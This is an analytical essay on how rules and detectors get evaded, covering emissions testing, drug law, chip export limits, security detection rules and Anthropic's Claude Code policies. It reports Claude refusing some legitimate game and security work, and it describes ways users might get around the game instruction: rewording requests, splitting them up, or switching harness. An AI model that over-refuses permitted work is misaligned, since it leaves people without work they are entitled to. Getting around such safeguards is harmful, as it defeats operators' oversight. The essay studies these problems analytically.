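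The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had no plan to catch anyone. John German, who helped to lead its American work, expected diesel cars sold in the US to be relatively clean and hoped to use the results to improve European ones. The council had researchers at West Virginia University drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They published the results in 2014:

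| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | at or below the limit on most routes |

The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, so at its worst the Jetta emitted about 1.5 grams. The researchers measured the target itself, emissions on the road, so they didn't need to find the software or even suspect that it existed. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the equipment. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation.

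A ban on defeat devices would not have closed the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The German motoring club ADAC found that diesel models from several other makers also emitted far more than the European limit in normal driving. A manufacturer can tune an engine to do well in the narrow range of conditions a test covers without programming it to detect the test. This case is closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, because the laboratory figure was accurate under test conditions but did not predict emissions outside them.

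The European Union adopted rules in 2016 that made on-road testing part of vehicle approval, and new models had to meet a limit on the road from September 2017. The test trip combines town, country and motorway driving in real traffic, so a manufacturer can't predict the car's speed from second to second. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or about 114. It justified part of this margin on the grounds that portable equipment is less accurate.

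Later studies suggest that the road test worked, at least for nitrogen oxides. Researchers measuring the exhaust of passing cars in European cities have found much lower levels from diesel cars approved under the new rules than from earlier ones. The test probably wasn't the only cause, since manufacturers had also just seen what the scandal cost Volkswagen. Emissions can still rise in conditions that the test doesn't cover, such as severe cold.

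A manufacturer could also try to recognise the road test, perhaps from the weight of the equipment or the length of the trip. Roadside sensors are harder to recognise because the car carries nothing unusual and the driver may not notice them.

### Metering as the remedy

Those who blame the proxy recommend measuring the target itself, under conditions that the subject can't distinguish from ordinary ones. If heavy use strained a subscription service, the seller would meter each customer's computing, whatever software used it. A Hermes user could then rename every file in the project without changing the meter reading. Only using less computing would lower it, which is what the seller wants.

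The invented seller has 100 subscribers who pay $200 a month. Of these, 95 use computing that costs the seller $50 each, and five use $5,000 worth each. Suppose each subscription now includes $200 of computing, and the seller charges for anything above that at cost. If the five carry on as before, each pays another $4,800, and the seller takes in $44,000, spends $29,750 and keeps $14,250. If they stop at the allowance, the seller takes in $20,000, spends $5,750 and still keeps $14,250. So the seller no longer has a financial reason to care which program the five are running.

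The seller has to meter usage in a unit that reflects its real cost. A harness that makes poor use of prompt caching costs the seller more for the same number of tokens, so the seller would have to charge more for text that its servers process afresh than for text they can reuse. The allowance included in a subscription could also create a new form of evasion. If each $200 subscription included $400 of computing, a heavy user could pose as several customers by opening several accounts, and the seller would lose up to $200 on each.

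Anthropic already metered consumption through its plans' quotas, but it had set them so high that it would lose money if many customers reached them. Lowering the quotas for everyone would also have affected people who typed all day in Claude Code. The credit scheme it announced in May 2026 and then paused was a compromise that would have charged full prices only for programmatic use. A program that imitated a person typing might therefore have escaped those prices.

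Metering also works only if the aim is to limit consumption. If Anthropic mainly wanted to keep competitors' harnesses off its plans, as Steinberger suspected, a meter would not have done that, because a light user of Hermes would have paid nothing extra.

Customers may also dislike a meter for good reasons. With a flat rate, they know in advance what they will pay, while someone who gives an agent a task can't easily predict how many tokens it will use. A mistake in the agent's instructions could run up a large bill overnight. A spending cap prevents that, but it may stop the agent halfway through the job. Light users would often pay less under a pure meter, but some would probably pay extra for a predictable bill. A seller that meters while its competitors offer flat rates could lose those customers.

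In other cases, the difficulty is the amount of work measuring takes. Metering tokens takes little extra work because every request already passes through the seller's servers. A road test needs equipment, a driver and a couple of hours for each car, so regulators test a sample and rely on it to represent the rest.

Some targets can't be measured when the rule-maker has to act. A school can't observe how well applicants will do before it admits them. Napster could count downloads exactly, but it had no way to tell which ones the copyright owner had authorised. Central banks have the same problem, even though many have dropped monetary targets and now aim at inflation itself. As CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy* explains, their decisions take effect after long and variable delays, so they need to know what inflation will be in one or two years. They have to estimate it from today's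 indicators, which are also proxies.

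## The view that rules should describe the conduct, not its name

Lawyers have long answered trivial evasion by forbidding conduct in general terms and letting a judge decide whether a particular case falls under the ban. They rely on people's ability to recognise, in many cases, conduct that no meter can detect, such as copying a video game or designing a powder to get around a ban. In the HERMES.md case, a judge deciding whether a customer was running another company's agent on a flat-rate plan would not care how the customer spelled the file name.

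### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic analysis of this choice, separates legal commands by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a *fixed rule*, which Kaplow simply calls a rule, before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a *standard*, such as a ban on driving too fast, a court settles the content afterwards. A court applying the speed limit only has to find out how fast the car was going, while a court applying the standard also has to decide what speed was too fast for that road on that day.

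The fixed rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study roads and accidents before they can choose a number. The standard usually costs more to use. Each driver has to guess what a court would think, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court has to do the work that the lawmakers skipped. The choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each to one case, and n the number of cases. The fixed rule is cheaper overall when:

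R − S < n(s − r)

Suppose a speed limit costs $1 million to work out and $100 per case, while a ban on driving too fast costs $100,000 to work out and $1,000 per case. The totals are equal at 1,000 cases, and beyond that the speed limit is cheaper.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out how it applies to them. A driver can read a speed limit on a sign, but if the law only bans driving too fast, the driver has to predict what speed a court would consider too fast.

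He also separates a law's level of detail from its timing, which helps explain what went wrong with HERMES.md. Anthropic's detector and a speed limit are both fixed rules, but a driver can't evade a speed limit by repainting the car. The detector was easy to evade because it referred to a name, and a fixed rule can refer to the conduct instead. Lawmakers who want to prevent trivial evasion can change what the rule refers to, leave the decision to a judge, or do both.

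### The Psychoactive Substances Act

The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lists controlled drugs by name or chemical family. A chemist can slightly alter a listed molecule to make an unlisted drug with much the same effect. Shops sold such drugs openly as "legal highs" until the government added them to the list, and by then chemists had often made new ones. The Home Office (2018), in a report on its drug-testing programme, reported that more than 500 new substances were controlled under the Act.

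The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers anything that can produce a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, with exemptions that include alcohol, caffeine, medicines and the drugs on the 1971 list. In effect, the UK kept its denylist and added default deny for sellers. A seller can't escape the definition by altering the molecule, because customers are paying for the effect.

Some defendants argued in court that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was exempt as a medicine and was not psychoactive, and that synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, were not psychoactive. The courts ruled that the Act covered both. The nitrous oxide rulings came from the Court of Appeal, so they bind lower courts.

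The Act came into force on May 26, 2016. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the results with the government's four aims:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| End open sale | 332 retailers stopped selling, and street dealers became the main source |
| End the "cat and mouse" game with chemists | new substances kept appearing |
| Reduce use | considerable fall among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24; no clear change among under-16s; no fall in prisons |
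| Reduce harm | fewer enquiries to the poisons service; deaths fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland |

The Home Office's review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's response, *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), called the review an admission of "extensive failure". Both had an interest in the verdict, since the Home Office was judging its own law and Transform campaigns for drug reform. Transform was right that the cat-and-mouse game between suppliers and the law had continued. Its claim that use had not fallen among homeless people was too sweeping, because the review found that use by vulnerable people had dropped sharply in some regions and not at all in others.

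The fall among adults is the best evidence for the Act. The ban covered the whole country at once, so the Home Office had no unaffected region to compare it with. It still thought the Act had probably caused much of the fall, because overall drug use had not dropped and people seemed as willing as before to admit to using these substances.

Working from few samples, the Home Office offered two explanations for why new substances kept appearing. The 1971 Act carries heavier penalties than the 2016 Act, so chemists still gain by making drugs that the 1971 Act doesn't list, even if the 2016 Act covers them. Chemists also sell worldwide, and many other countries still ban drugs by name.

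In the cases the review describes, no seller persuaded a court that a substance fell outside the definition. Sellers went on trading in secret and risked arrest. Police recorded 492 arrests by the end of 2016 and 989 seizures by March 2017. Interviews and similar research suggest that prices rose and the drugs became harder to find. The general definition closed the legal way round the ban and left police with the ordinary problem of detecting illegal sales.

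### The A800 and the chip thresholds

The United States had a similar problem with computer chips and dealt with it mainly by choosing better numbers. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of chips that companies use to train advanced AI, in order to slow China's military development. The restriction covered only chips that reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The transfer rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

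Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and transferred 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but transferred only 400, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. A company spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia broke no rule by selling it. Anyone can see exactly where a fixed rule sets its limit, so Nvidia could design a product to stay below it.

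The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, decided that the limit was in the wrong place. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the transfer rate as a criterion and kept the processing score. This change alone restricted the A800 and a newer chip, the H800, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*.

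A buyer could still have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of weaker chips. The Bureau therefore added a measure of *performance density*, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A high density usually means an efficient modern design. For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 limits would treat four invented examples as follows:

| Processing score | Area (mm²) | Density | Export to China |
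|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 800 | 6.25 | needs a licence, because the score is at least 4,800 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 8.0 | needs a licence, because the score is at least 1,600 and the density at least 5.92 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 4.0 | needs 25 days' notice to the Bureau, which may then require a licence |
| 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 | unrestricted |

A designer can still avoid the density limit by spreading the same processing power over more silicon, but the chip then costs more to make and is usually less efficient. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the density limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds", but it did not prevent all of them. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for one of the notice requirements. In April 2025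 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

The 2023 rule also left officials to judge whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. Chips that were not, and that score below 4,800, escape the restrictions, an exception meant for gaming chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected officials to look at a chip's features and its maker's publicity. A maker can rewrite a press release at almost no cost, but removing a high-speed connection makes the chip less useful to a data centre.

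The United States has since loosened its policy. Under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in January, officials decide case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Previously, they refused these exports by default. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before export. Officials still refuse by default to allow exports of the same chips to China from a third country.

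The new ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 limit. The Bureau cited a policy reason for the change, the benefits of American leadership in AI, so the increase doesn't show that evasion had defeated the old limits. Sellers still need a licence. Applications for chips below the ceiling qualify for consideration, and officials judge each one.

### Two sentences in Claude Code's prompt

Around October 27, 2026, users noticed that Anthropic had added an instruction about video games to Claude Code's system prompt for its Opus 5.5 model. The instruction relied on the model itself to judge requests. Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change on October 30. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), he said Anthropic had added two sentences to steer Claude away from "recreating someone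 else's specific game", because using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks the company's usage policy. He said original games, games in a familiar genre and games built from a user's own designs and assets were "meant to keep working".

Osmani did not publish the two sentences. The wording in circulation comes from a screenshot that a user called Chasm posted on X. In the screenshot, the second sentence prohibits Claude from recreating a specific existing game "even if it is renamed or called original". Tom's Hardware thought the screenshot might well be genuine but could not confirm it. Most of the text agrees with Osmani's description, but he did not mention renaming, so the evidence is weakest for the clause that most directly addresses trivial evasion.

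Developers soon complained that Claude was refusing legitimate work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most detailed complaint, from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, which makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the physical games. The owner wrote that a "blanket category rule" could not distinguish piracy from commissioned work, and asked Anthropic to give professionals a way to verify their projects.

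Claude may have applied the instruction correctly here. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* reports that the owner first called the work licensed, then withdrew the word because the games' publishers had not authorised it. Buying a board game doesn't give anyone the right to copy or adapt its protected material. In other complaints, Claude's refusal looks more like a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* mentions a refusal to replicate a game mechanic, which copyright generally doesn't protect. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody has published an independent check of the projects.

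The owner of Conflict Simulations also reported that Claude kept working after the instruction appeared. It began to refuse only when the owner asked whether the instruction applied, and it kept refusing in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suggested that the project's saved notes or git history now contained the refusal and influenced later sessions. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, text in a project's history had again changed how Claude Code treated a customer.

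Anthropic's automated support told the owner that the policy allowed no exceptions. Staff later took over the case, and the owner filed an appeal. Osmani said Anthropic would keep adjusting the instruction, and asked developers to send him cases where Claude had refused to work on something of theirs. By early November, Anthropic had not published criteria for borderline projects, a count of refusals or a process for verifying commissioned work.

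Some of the complaints from the same weeks were about Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards, which had blocked one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. Other users reported refusals of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). On October 6, Anthropic had announced limits on access to its models' advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Tom's Hardware said the timing might be a coincidence. Osmani's statement covered only games, so the cybersecurity refusals don't show how well the game instruction works.

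### What a judge gains and loses

Judging by meaning defeats the easiest kind of evasion. A drug seller gains nothing under the 2016 Act by altering a molecule, and a competent judge can recognise a familiar game under a new name. An AI model also changes Kaplow's comparison of the costs of rules and standards. Court time is expensive, so societies use fixed rules for conduct that happens millions of times a day. A model can assess every request at little cost, so an operator can afford to use a standard where a legislature could not.

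Standards give people less notice of what is required than specific rules do. Nvidia knew in advance exactly which chips it could sell under the Bureau's 2022 rule. A seller of nitrous oxide could read the 2016 Act and still need the Court of Appeal to say whether it applied. Claude Code's users had even less notice, because Anthropic had not published its instruction. Anthropic could fix much of this problem by publishing the wording with examples of projects it does and does not cover, and a judge could still recognize the same conduct under a new name.

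The results also depend on the judge's skill and consistency. Two trial courts may disagree, but an appeal court can settle the question. Over time, its decisions turn a vague standard into something closer to a fixed rule. A decision in one Claude session, however, doesn't bind the next. If the report from Conflict Simulations is accurate, Claude treated the same kind of work differently depending on whether the user had asked about the instruction.

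People can also argue with a judge. The sellers of nitrous oxide argued in public against a prosecutor and lost, but a Claude Code user argues alone with the model and can start again after each refusal. The user might describe a copied game as a new one in the same genre, or ask for it one piece at a time so that no single request looks like copying. A court usually sees the finished product, whereas Claude has to decide before the product exists and may have only the user's description. Nobody has published a test of how often such arguments get around the October instruction.

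A user may not need to argue to get around the instruction. Anthropic put it in Claude Code's prompt, so Tom's Hardware expected that people could avoid it by using the same model through another harness. However well Claude judges, the instruction can't affect a session that doesn't include it. Osmani described it as a way to steer Claude, which is a more modest aim than preventing every copy.

### When a named list is still the better choice

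A list works well when the people applying it need a quick and certain answer. The 2022 chip rule also covered any product "identified elsewhere" in the export regulations that matched the restricted chips' performance. Exporters told the Bureau that this was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, because they had to check so many kinds of product. In 2023 the Bureau replaced this catch-all with nine named categories but kept the performance test within each one, so a seller could not avoid the rule by renaming a product.

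Severe penalties are another reason to name things in advance, since people should be able to know before they act that they risk a long prison sentence. The UK has kept the 1971 list alongside the general ban. Ministers can add a substance to the list after expert advice on its harms, according to a government answer republished on Parallel Parliament. The general ban covers a new drug as soon as it is made, which gives the experts time to decide whether it belongs on the list.

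A marker can also help decide whom to question. CSET explains that factories making chips to other companies' designs can't easily calculate from a design file whether a chip will exceed the export limits. The Bureau therefore told them to treat a design as a warning sign if it has more than 50 billion transistors and will be used with high-bandwidth memory. A factory that sees both has to investigate further. An innocent customer may have to answer questions, but doesn't lose the order just for matching the description.

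Even a file name can be a good marker when nobody gains by changing it. In its 2023 request for comments on the chip rule, the Bureau asked companies to begin the names of confidential files with "BC" and public ones with "P". It would treat any other file as public, so a company with trade secrets had a strong reason to name its files correctly.

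## How much it costs to evade a detection rule

What someone loses by evading a detection rule depends on the marker the rule looks for. A company that misnamed a confidential file could lose its trade secrets, but a Hermes user could change "HERMES.md" to "hermes.md" and lose nothing. Defenders of detection tend to assume that evasion has a downside and critics tend to assume that it has none, and each assumption is true of some markers. Researchers have tested several kinds.

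### When evasion pays

Let b be what someone gains by breaking a rule, c the cost of removing or changing the marker, L the penalty, and p' the chance that the operator catches the evader anyway. L includes everything that the evader would then lose, such as an account or a gain that has to be paid back. If obeying the rule is worth zero, evading it is worth b − c − p'L on average. Evasion therefore beats compliance when:

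c + p'L < b

Two examples with invented numbers show how much depends on c. In the first, a Hermes user saves $150 a month by staying on the flat rate, and typing a file name differently takes about ten cents' worth of time. The provider has a 10% chance of noticing anyway and would then close an account worth $100 to the user.

In the second case, someone advertises a shop on a forum whose filter rejects every post that contains a web link. A month of posts with links would earn $150. Without the links, readers would have to search for the shop by name, and the advertiser would lose 95% of the sales. The moderators also have a 10% chance of catching the advertiser, whose account is also worth $100.

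| | Renaming a file | Leaving out the link |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule (b) | $150 | $150 |
| Cost of evasion (c) | $0.10 | $142.50 |
| Expected penalty (p'L) | $10 | $10 |
| Result of evading | gain of $139.90 | loss of $2.50 |

At a 10% chance of detection, the provider would need a penalty of about $1,500 to deter the Hermes user. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if the provider caught every evader, one who lost a $100 account would still gain $49.90. The forum deters the advertiser with the same modest penalty because its filter detects something the advertiser needs.

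A rule-breaker could also leave the marker in place and be detected with probability p. Hiding the marker is worthwhile when c < (p − p')L. When c = 0, hiding is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of detection at all. An operator that relies on a marker with c = 0 should therefore expect rule-breakers who know about it to remove it.

### How detectors cope with small changes

A simple way to test a detector is to disguise an attack it catches and check whether it still catches it. *Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) tested three widely used commercial virus scanners against disguises that hackers commonly used, and found the scanners' resistance "very poor". A follow-up paper, *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005), attributed this to the scanners matching patterns in a program's code without taking into account what its instructions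 did.

Companies have a similar problem when they look for intruders who are already inside their networks. They collect records of logins, program starts and other events in one central system, then search them with rules written by experts. Many use rules from Sigma, a large public collection. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined all 292 Sigma rules that looked for suspicious program starts on Windows in February 2021. These made up 41% of the collection.

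For each rule, the researchers tried to run a command that triggered it, then looked for another way to write the command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any rule that the original had not triggered. They completely evaded 110 rules (38%). They partly evaded another 19 (7%), getting round at least one of several alternative conditions in each. They thought evasion might be possible for another 51, but lacked the software or the time to confirm it. Twelve more rules were faulty and did not detect what they were meant to.

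The changes were minor, such as putting parts of a command in a different order. Anyone who can run a command can usually choose how to write it, so c was close to zero for these rules. An attacker might also evade a rule by accident, by writing the command differently from the example the rule's author had in mind. Uetz and colleagues found no reliable data on how often real attackers evade rules, whether deliberately or by accident.

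They doubted that rule writers could solve the problem by adding the missing variants, because there are too many. Their remedy is a program called AMIDES, which compares each new command with the search terms in the existing rules and with harmless commands from the company's own records. It raises an alert if the command is more like the search terms than like the harmless commands, even if no rule matches exactly. It also lists the ten rules the attacker most likely evaded, so an analyst knows what to look for.

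The method relies on a limit to how far an attacker can disguise a command. The operating system has to receive the program's name in a form it can run, and the program has to be able to parse its instructions. A disguised command therefore tends to keep much of the original wording.

Uetz and colleagues tested AMIDES on four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users. They trained it on the first two weeks, then ran it on the other two weeks plus 512 evasions they had written themselves. It caught 358 of the evasions (70%) and raised no false alerts on about 74 million harmless events. They could catch 75% by making AMIDES more sensitive, but then only about one alert in ten was real, which works out to roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks.

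The 70% comes from evasions designed to get past the Sigma rules. An attacker who knew about AMIDES could add harmless-looking terms to a command, much as spammers add innocent words to a message. Uetz and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because an attacker inside a company's network may have only one chance to avoid an alert, but they didn't test it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers got past the safety defences of AI language models by adapting their methods to those defences.

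### The cost of finding the marker

Evaders also have to find out what the detector looks for. Sasha-id had to run a series of tests to find the string "HERMES.md", though typing the name differently would then have taken seconds. If F is the cost of finding the marker, m the cost of changing it each time, and n the number of times the evader uses the discovery, the cost per use is:

c = F/n + m

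Suppose the search takes an evening worth $300 and each change costs ten cents. Someone who evades the rule once pays $300.10, which is more than the $150 gain in the earlier example. Over a thousand uses, the cost falls to 40 cents per use. If the discoverer publishes the marker, everyone else pays only ten cents per change. So secrecy can protect a weak marker for a while and then suddenly stop working.

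Research on spam filters gives some evidence of how much effort this search takes. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate mail. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that adding random or common words didn't work against a naive Bayesian filter, which scores words much as Graham's did. A spammer needed words that the specific filter associated with legitimate mail, and those are harder to guess.

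A spammer can learn about a filter by sending test messages and seeing which ones arrive. Earlier research, including the spam game by Dalvi and colleagues, assumed that the attacker already knows everything about the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised that assumption and asked how much an attacker has to learn. For filters that score each feature of a message and add up the scores, they gave efficient methods of learning enough from the filter's decisions to evade it.

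They measured the cost of a disguise by its distance from the message that the spammer really wants to send. Let xᵢ* be the value of feature i in that message, xᵢ its value in the disguised version, and aᵢ the cost of changing it by one unit. The total cost is:

c = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

An extra word at the end might have an aᵢ near zero, while removing the link to the shop could lose the attacker most of the sales. Adding more features to a filter therefore doesn't help much if the attacker can still evade it by changing only features with a low aᵢ.

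Christodorescu and Jha had found a similar weakness in virus scanners, where a hacker could work out which pattern a scanner used to recognise a malicious program by testing disguised versions of it. The search is even easier with Sigma because its rules are public. An attacker can install them on a private computer and adjust an attack until no rule matches it, without alerting the target company.

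### Two scales for ranking markers

Security analysts rarely know b, c or L in dollars, but they can often tell which of two markers is harder to change. In 2013 the analyst David Bianco noticed that companies were making poor use of a detailed public report on a group of hackers. They searched for the web domains it listed and paid less attention to its description of how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. His diagram, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), ranks markers by how much trouble blocking each one causes attackers.

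File hashes are at the bottom because any edit to a file changes its hash. IP addresses come next, since a capable attacker can easily switch to a new one. Domain names are slightly harder to replace because someone has to register and host them. The traces that an attacker's software leaves on a network or computer rank higher, followed by the software itself, and the attacker's methods are at the top.

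The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the non-profit organisation MITRE, turned the idea into a scoring method in 2023. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page defines the *robustness* of a detection rule as the effort an adversary needs to evade it, which is c in the inequality. Its method, Summiting the Pyramid, has five levels:

1. **Ephemeral values**, which an attacker can change quickly and cheaply.
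2. **Signs of a tool that the attacker brings**, which the attacker can usually modify or replace.
3. **Signs of a tool that was already on the computer**, over which the attacker has less control.
4. **Signs that some ways of carrying out a technique always leave.**
5. **Signs that every way of carrying it out leaves.**

The two scales agree about most markers but disagree about file names:

| Marker | Pyramid of Pain | Summiting the Pyramid |
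|---|---|---|
| File hash | lowest of six levels | level 1 |
| File name | fourth of six | level 1 |
| Tool | fifth of six | level 2 or 3 |
| Behaviour | highest | level 4 or 5 |

Bianco put distinctive file names in the middle of the pyramid. He reasoned that an attacker whose file name is detected has to work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it, though he admitted the fix might be trivial. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search* puts file names on the lowest level, with hashes. The lowest level seems to fit the HERMES.md detector better, because nobody had to change any software to avoid the string.

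Behaviour ranks highest on both scales because it is closest to what the attacker is trying to do. A thief who wants to copy a database can rename the program that copies it, or write a new one, and still get the data. To avoid a rule that detects the copying itself, the thief has to find another way to get the data or give up. According to Bianco, the most time-consuming change a defender could force on an attacker was to learn new ways of working.

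The levels rank kinds of sign, however, and a badly written rule can be easy to evade even if it looks for a good sign. The Center puts the wording of commands at level 2 or 3, yet Uetz and colleagues achieved all their evasions by changing that wording, because many of the rules required an exact match. A rule's level is therefore only a rough guide to how hard the rule is to evade.

Many rules look for more than one sign. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives simple formulas for their robustness, R:

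R(A and B) = min(R(A), R(B))

R(A or B) = max(R(A), R(B))

If a rule requires both signs, an attacker can evade it by removing the easier one. For example, a rule that looks for a suspicious file name together with a level 5 behaviour has a robustness of 1, because renaming the file is enough. Napster's first filter had this weakness, since it needed both an artist and a title to block a new file name. A rule that reacts to either sign forces the attacker to remove both, but it also raises more false alarms.

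Exceptions can also make a rule easier to evade. Suppose a company's rule reports every program that copies the whole customer database, except one called "backup.exe". An intruder can avoid the alert by giving their program the same name. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) therefore advises defenders to base exceptions on details that an attacker would find hard to change.

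### Markers that the evader needs

A marker is robust to the extent that the evader can't give it up without giving up what he wants. If removing it costs a share s of the benefit, then c = sb, and evasion pays only when:

p'L < (1 − s)b

When s is close to zero, as with a renamed file, the operator has to rely on the penalty and the chance of catching evaders by other means. When s is 0.95, as with the forum advertiser, a small expected penalty is enough to deter evasion. When s is 1, evasion is never worthwhile, even without a penalty.

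Attacks on websites provide a practical test of such markers. After somebody discloses a flaw in a program, researchers often publish code that shows how to exploit it. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents Encore, a tool that reads this code, works out what the attack has to send to the server or make the server do, and turns those steps into detection rules. An attacker can rewrite the rest of the exploit code, but the attack won't work unless the server receives something that triggers the flaw.

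Shoaib and colleagues tested the rules on records of attacks against 45 flaws. Each attack used different code from the code Encore read. The rules detected attacks on 43 of the flaws. For 12 of them, Encore had a rule that recognised part of the attack itself, and these rules raised no alerts on 27,081 harmless requests.

The other detections relied on requests to the vulnerable part of a site. An attacker may be unable to exploit the flaw without using that part, but ordinary visitors may also need to use it. In a smaller test on three applications, rules of this kind flagged 27 of 736 harmless requests, so an analyst has to treat their alerts as leads.

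The researchers also tried turning every fixed string in the published code into a rule. Those rules flagged 676 legitimate requests, because attack programs also contain text that appears in everyday web traffic, such as the name of a browser. The attack doesn't depend on most of this text, so such rules would also be easy to evade.

This experiment shows that a rule based on one person's code can often detect another person's attack. But the second programmer had no particular reason to avoid Encore's rules, so the results are weaker evidence about attackers who have read them.

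*PerSpectron* (2026) tests a detector against disguised versions of Spectre, an attack that tricks a processor into revealing secret data through side effects of its work. The detector monitors activity inside the processor instead of the attacking program's text. The researchers rewrote the attack in a dozen ways and kept the new versions out of the detector's training. The detector caught all of them as early as it caught the original.

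All the versions leaked data at the same rate, so this test doesn't show whether an attacker could evade the detector by leaking more slowly. Even if that worked, the attacker would steal less data in a given time.

### Other ways to the same end

The principle fails when the evader needs the result but not the behaviour that the rule detects. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) gives the example of an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time. The intruder can use several built-in tools or edit the system's settings directly. Security teams often mark such a technique as covered if they have any rule for it. Feffer proposes counting the ways of carrying it out, so a team that detects two of eight would report its coverage as 2/8.

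Even that fraction can be too reassuring. If an attacker knows all eight methods, the cost of evasion is the cost of switching to the cheapest one that the rules miss:

c = min(cᵢ), over every method i that the rules miss

Suppose the team extends its coverage from two methods to seven, but an attacker can learn an eighth for $5. Evasion still costs at most $5. The five new rules mainly help against attackers who don't know the eighth method or whose tools can't use it.

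Adams and colleagues recommend looking for a *spanning set*, a set of signs that appears however the attacker carries out the technique. In Feffer's example, Windows records scheduled tasks in its own settings, and the Center rates those entries level 5. A rule that monitors those entries can detect a task regardless of which tool created it.

This closes off the alternatives within one technique, but the intruder may be able to keep a program running without a scheduled task, just as Napster's users could copy music through Gnutella. Someone therefore has to decide how broadly to define what the evader wants. A sign that intruders can't avoid when they schedule a task may be easy to avoid if they only want to stay inside the network.

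Broader signs also appear more often in harmless activity. Many legitimate programs schedule tasks, for example to install updates. The Center's *Definitions* page says that precision is high for file hashes but can be hard to achieve further up the pyramid. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* says that attackers' ways of working are harder for defenders to identify and use than hashes or internet addresses. The markers that evaders can change most easily are therefore often the easiest for defenders to adopt, which helps explain why they remain popular.

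Anthropic faced both problems in April. The name of a file in a commit message was a level 1 marker. Anthropic could instead have searched for the standard instructions that Hermes sends to the model, but Hermes's maker could have reworded them in its next version. Hermes users could not have stopped sending automated requests without giving up the agent. But customers who ran their own scripts through `claude -p` also sent automated requests, which the policy at the time allowed.

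## Who is caught after the evaders have adapted

Using a weak marker can be worse than having no detector, because it flags innocent people who carry the marker as well as a few careless rule-breakers. Most of the innocent people don't know the marker exists, so they go on carrying it after the careful rule-breakers have removed it.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and 2,000 of them break a rule. The marker appears on 1,800 of those accounts and on 500 innocent ones, so its precision is 1,800 in 2,300, or 78%. The provider then starts charging everyone who has the marker. Of the 1,800 rule-breakers, 95% remove it and keep breaking the rule. The marker now appears on only 90 rule-breaking accounts and the same 500 innocent ones, so its precision falls to 90 in 590, or 15%.

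The provider hasn't changed the detector, which still flags about one innocent user in 200, so an engineer who monitored only that rate would see nothing wrong. Precision also depends on how many rule-breakers carry the marker, and a test done before they had a reason to hide it can't predict that. Innocent users may learn about the marker too, but even if half of those who carry it removed it, precision would recover only to 26%.

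### Telling compliance from evasion

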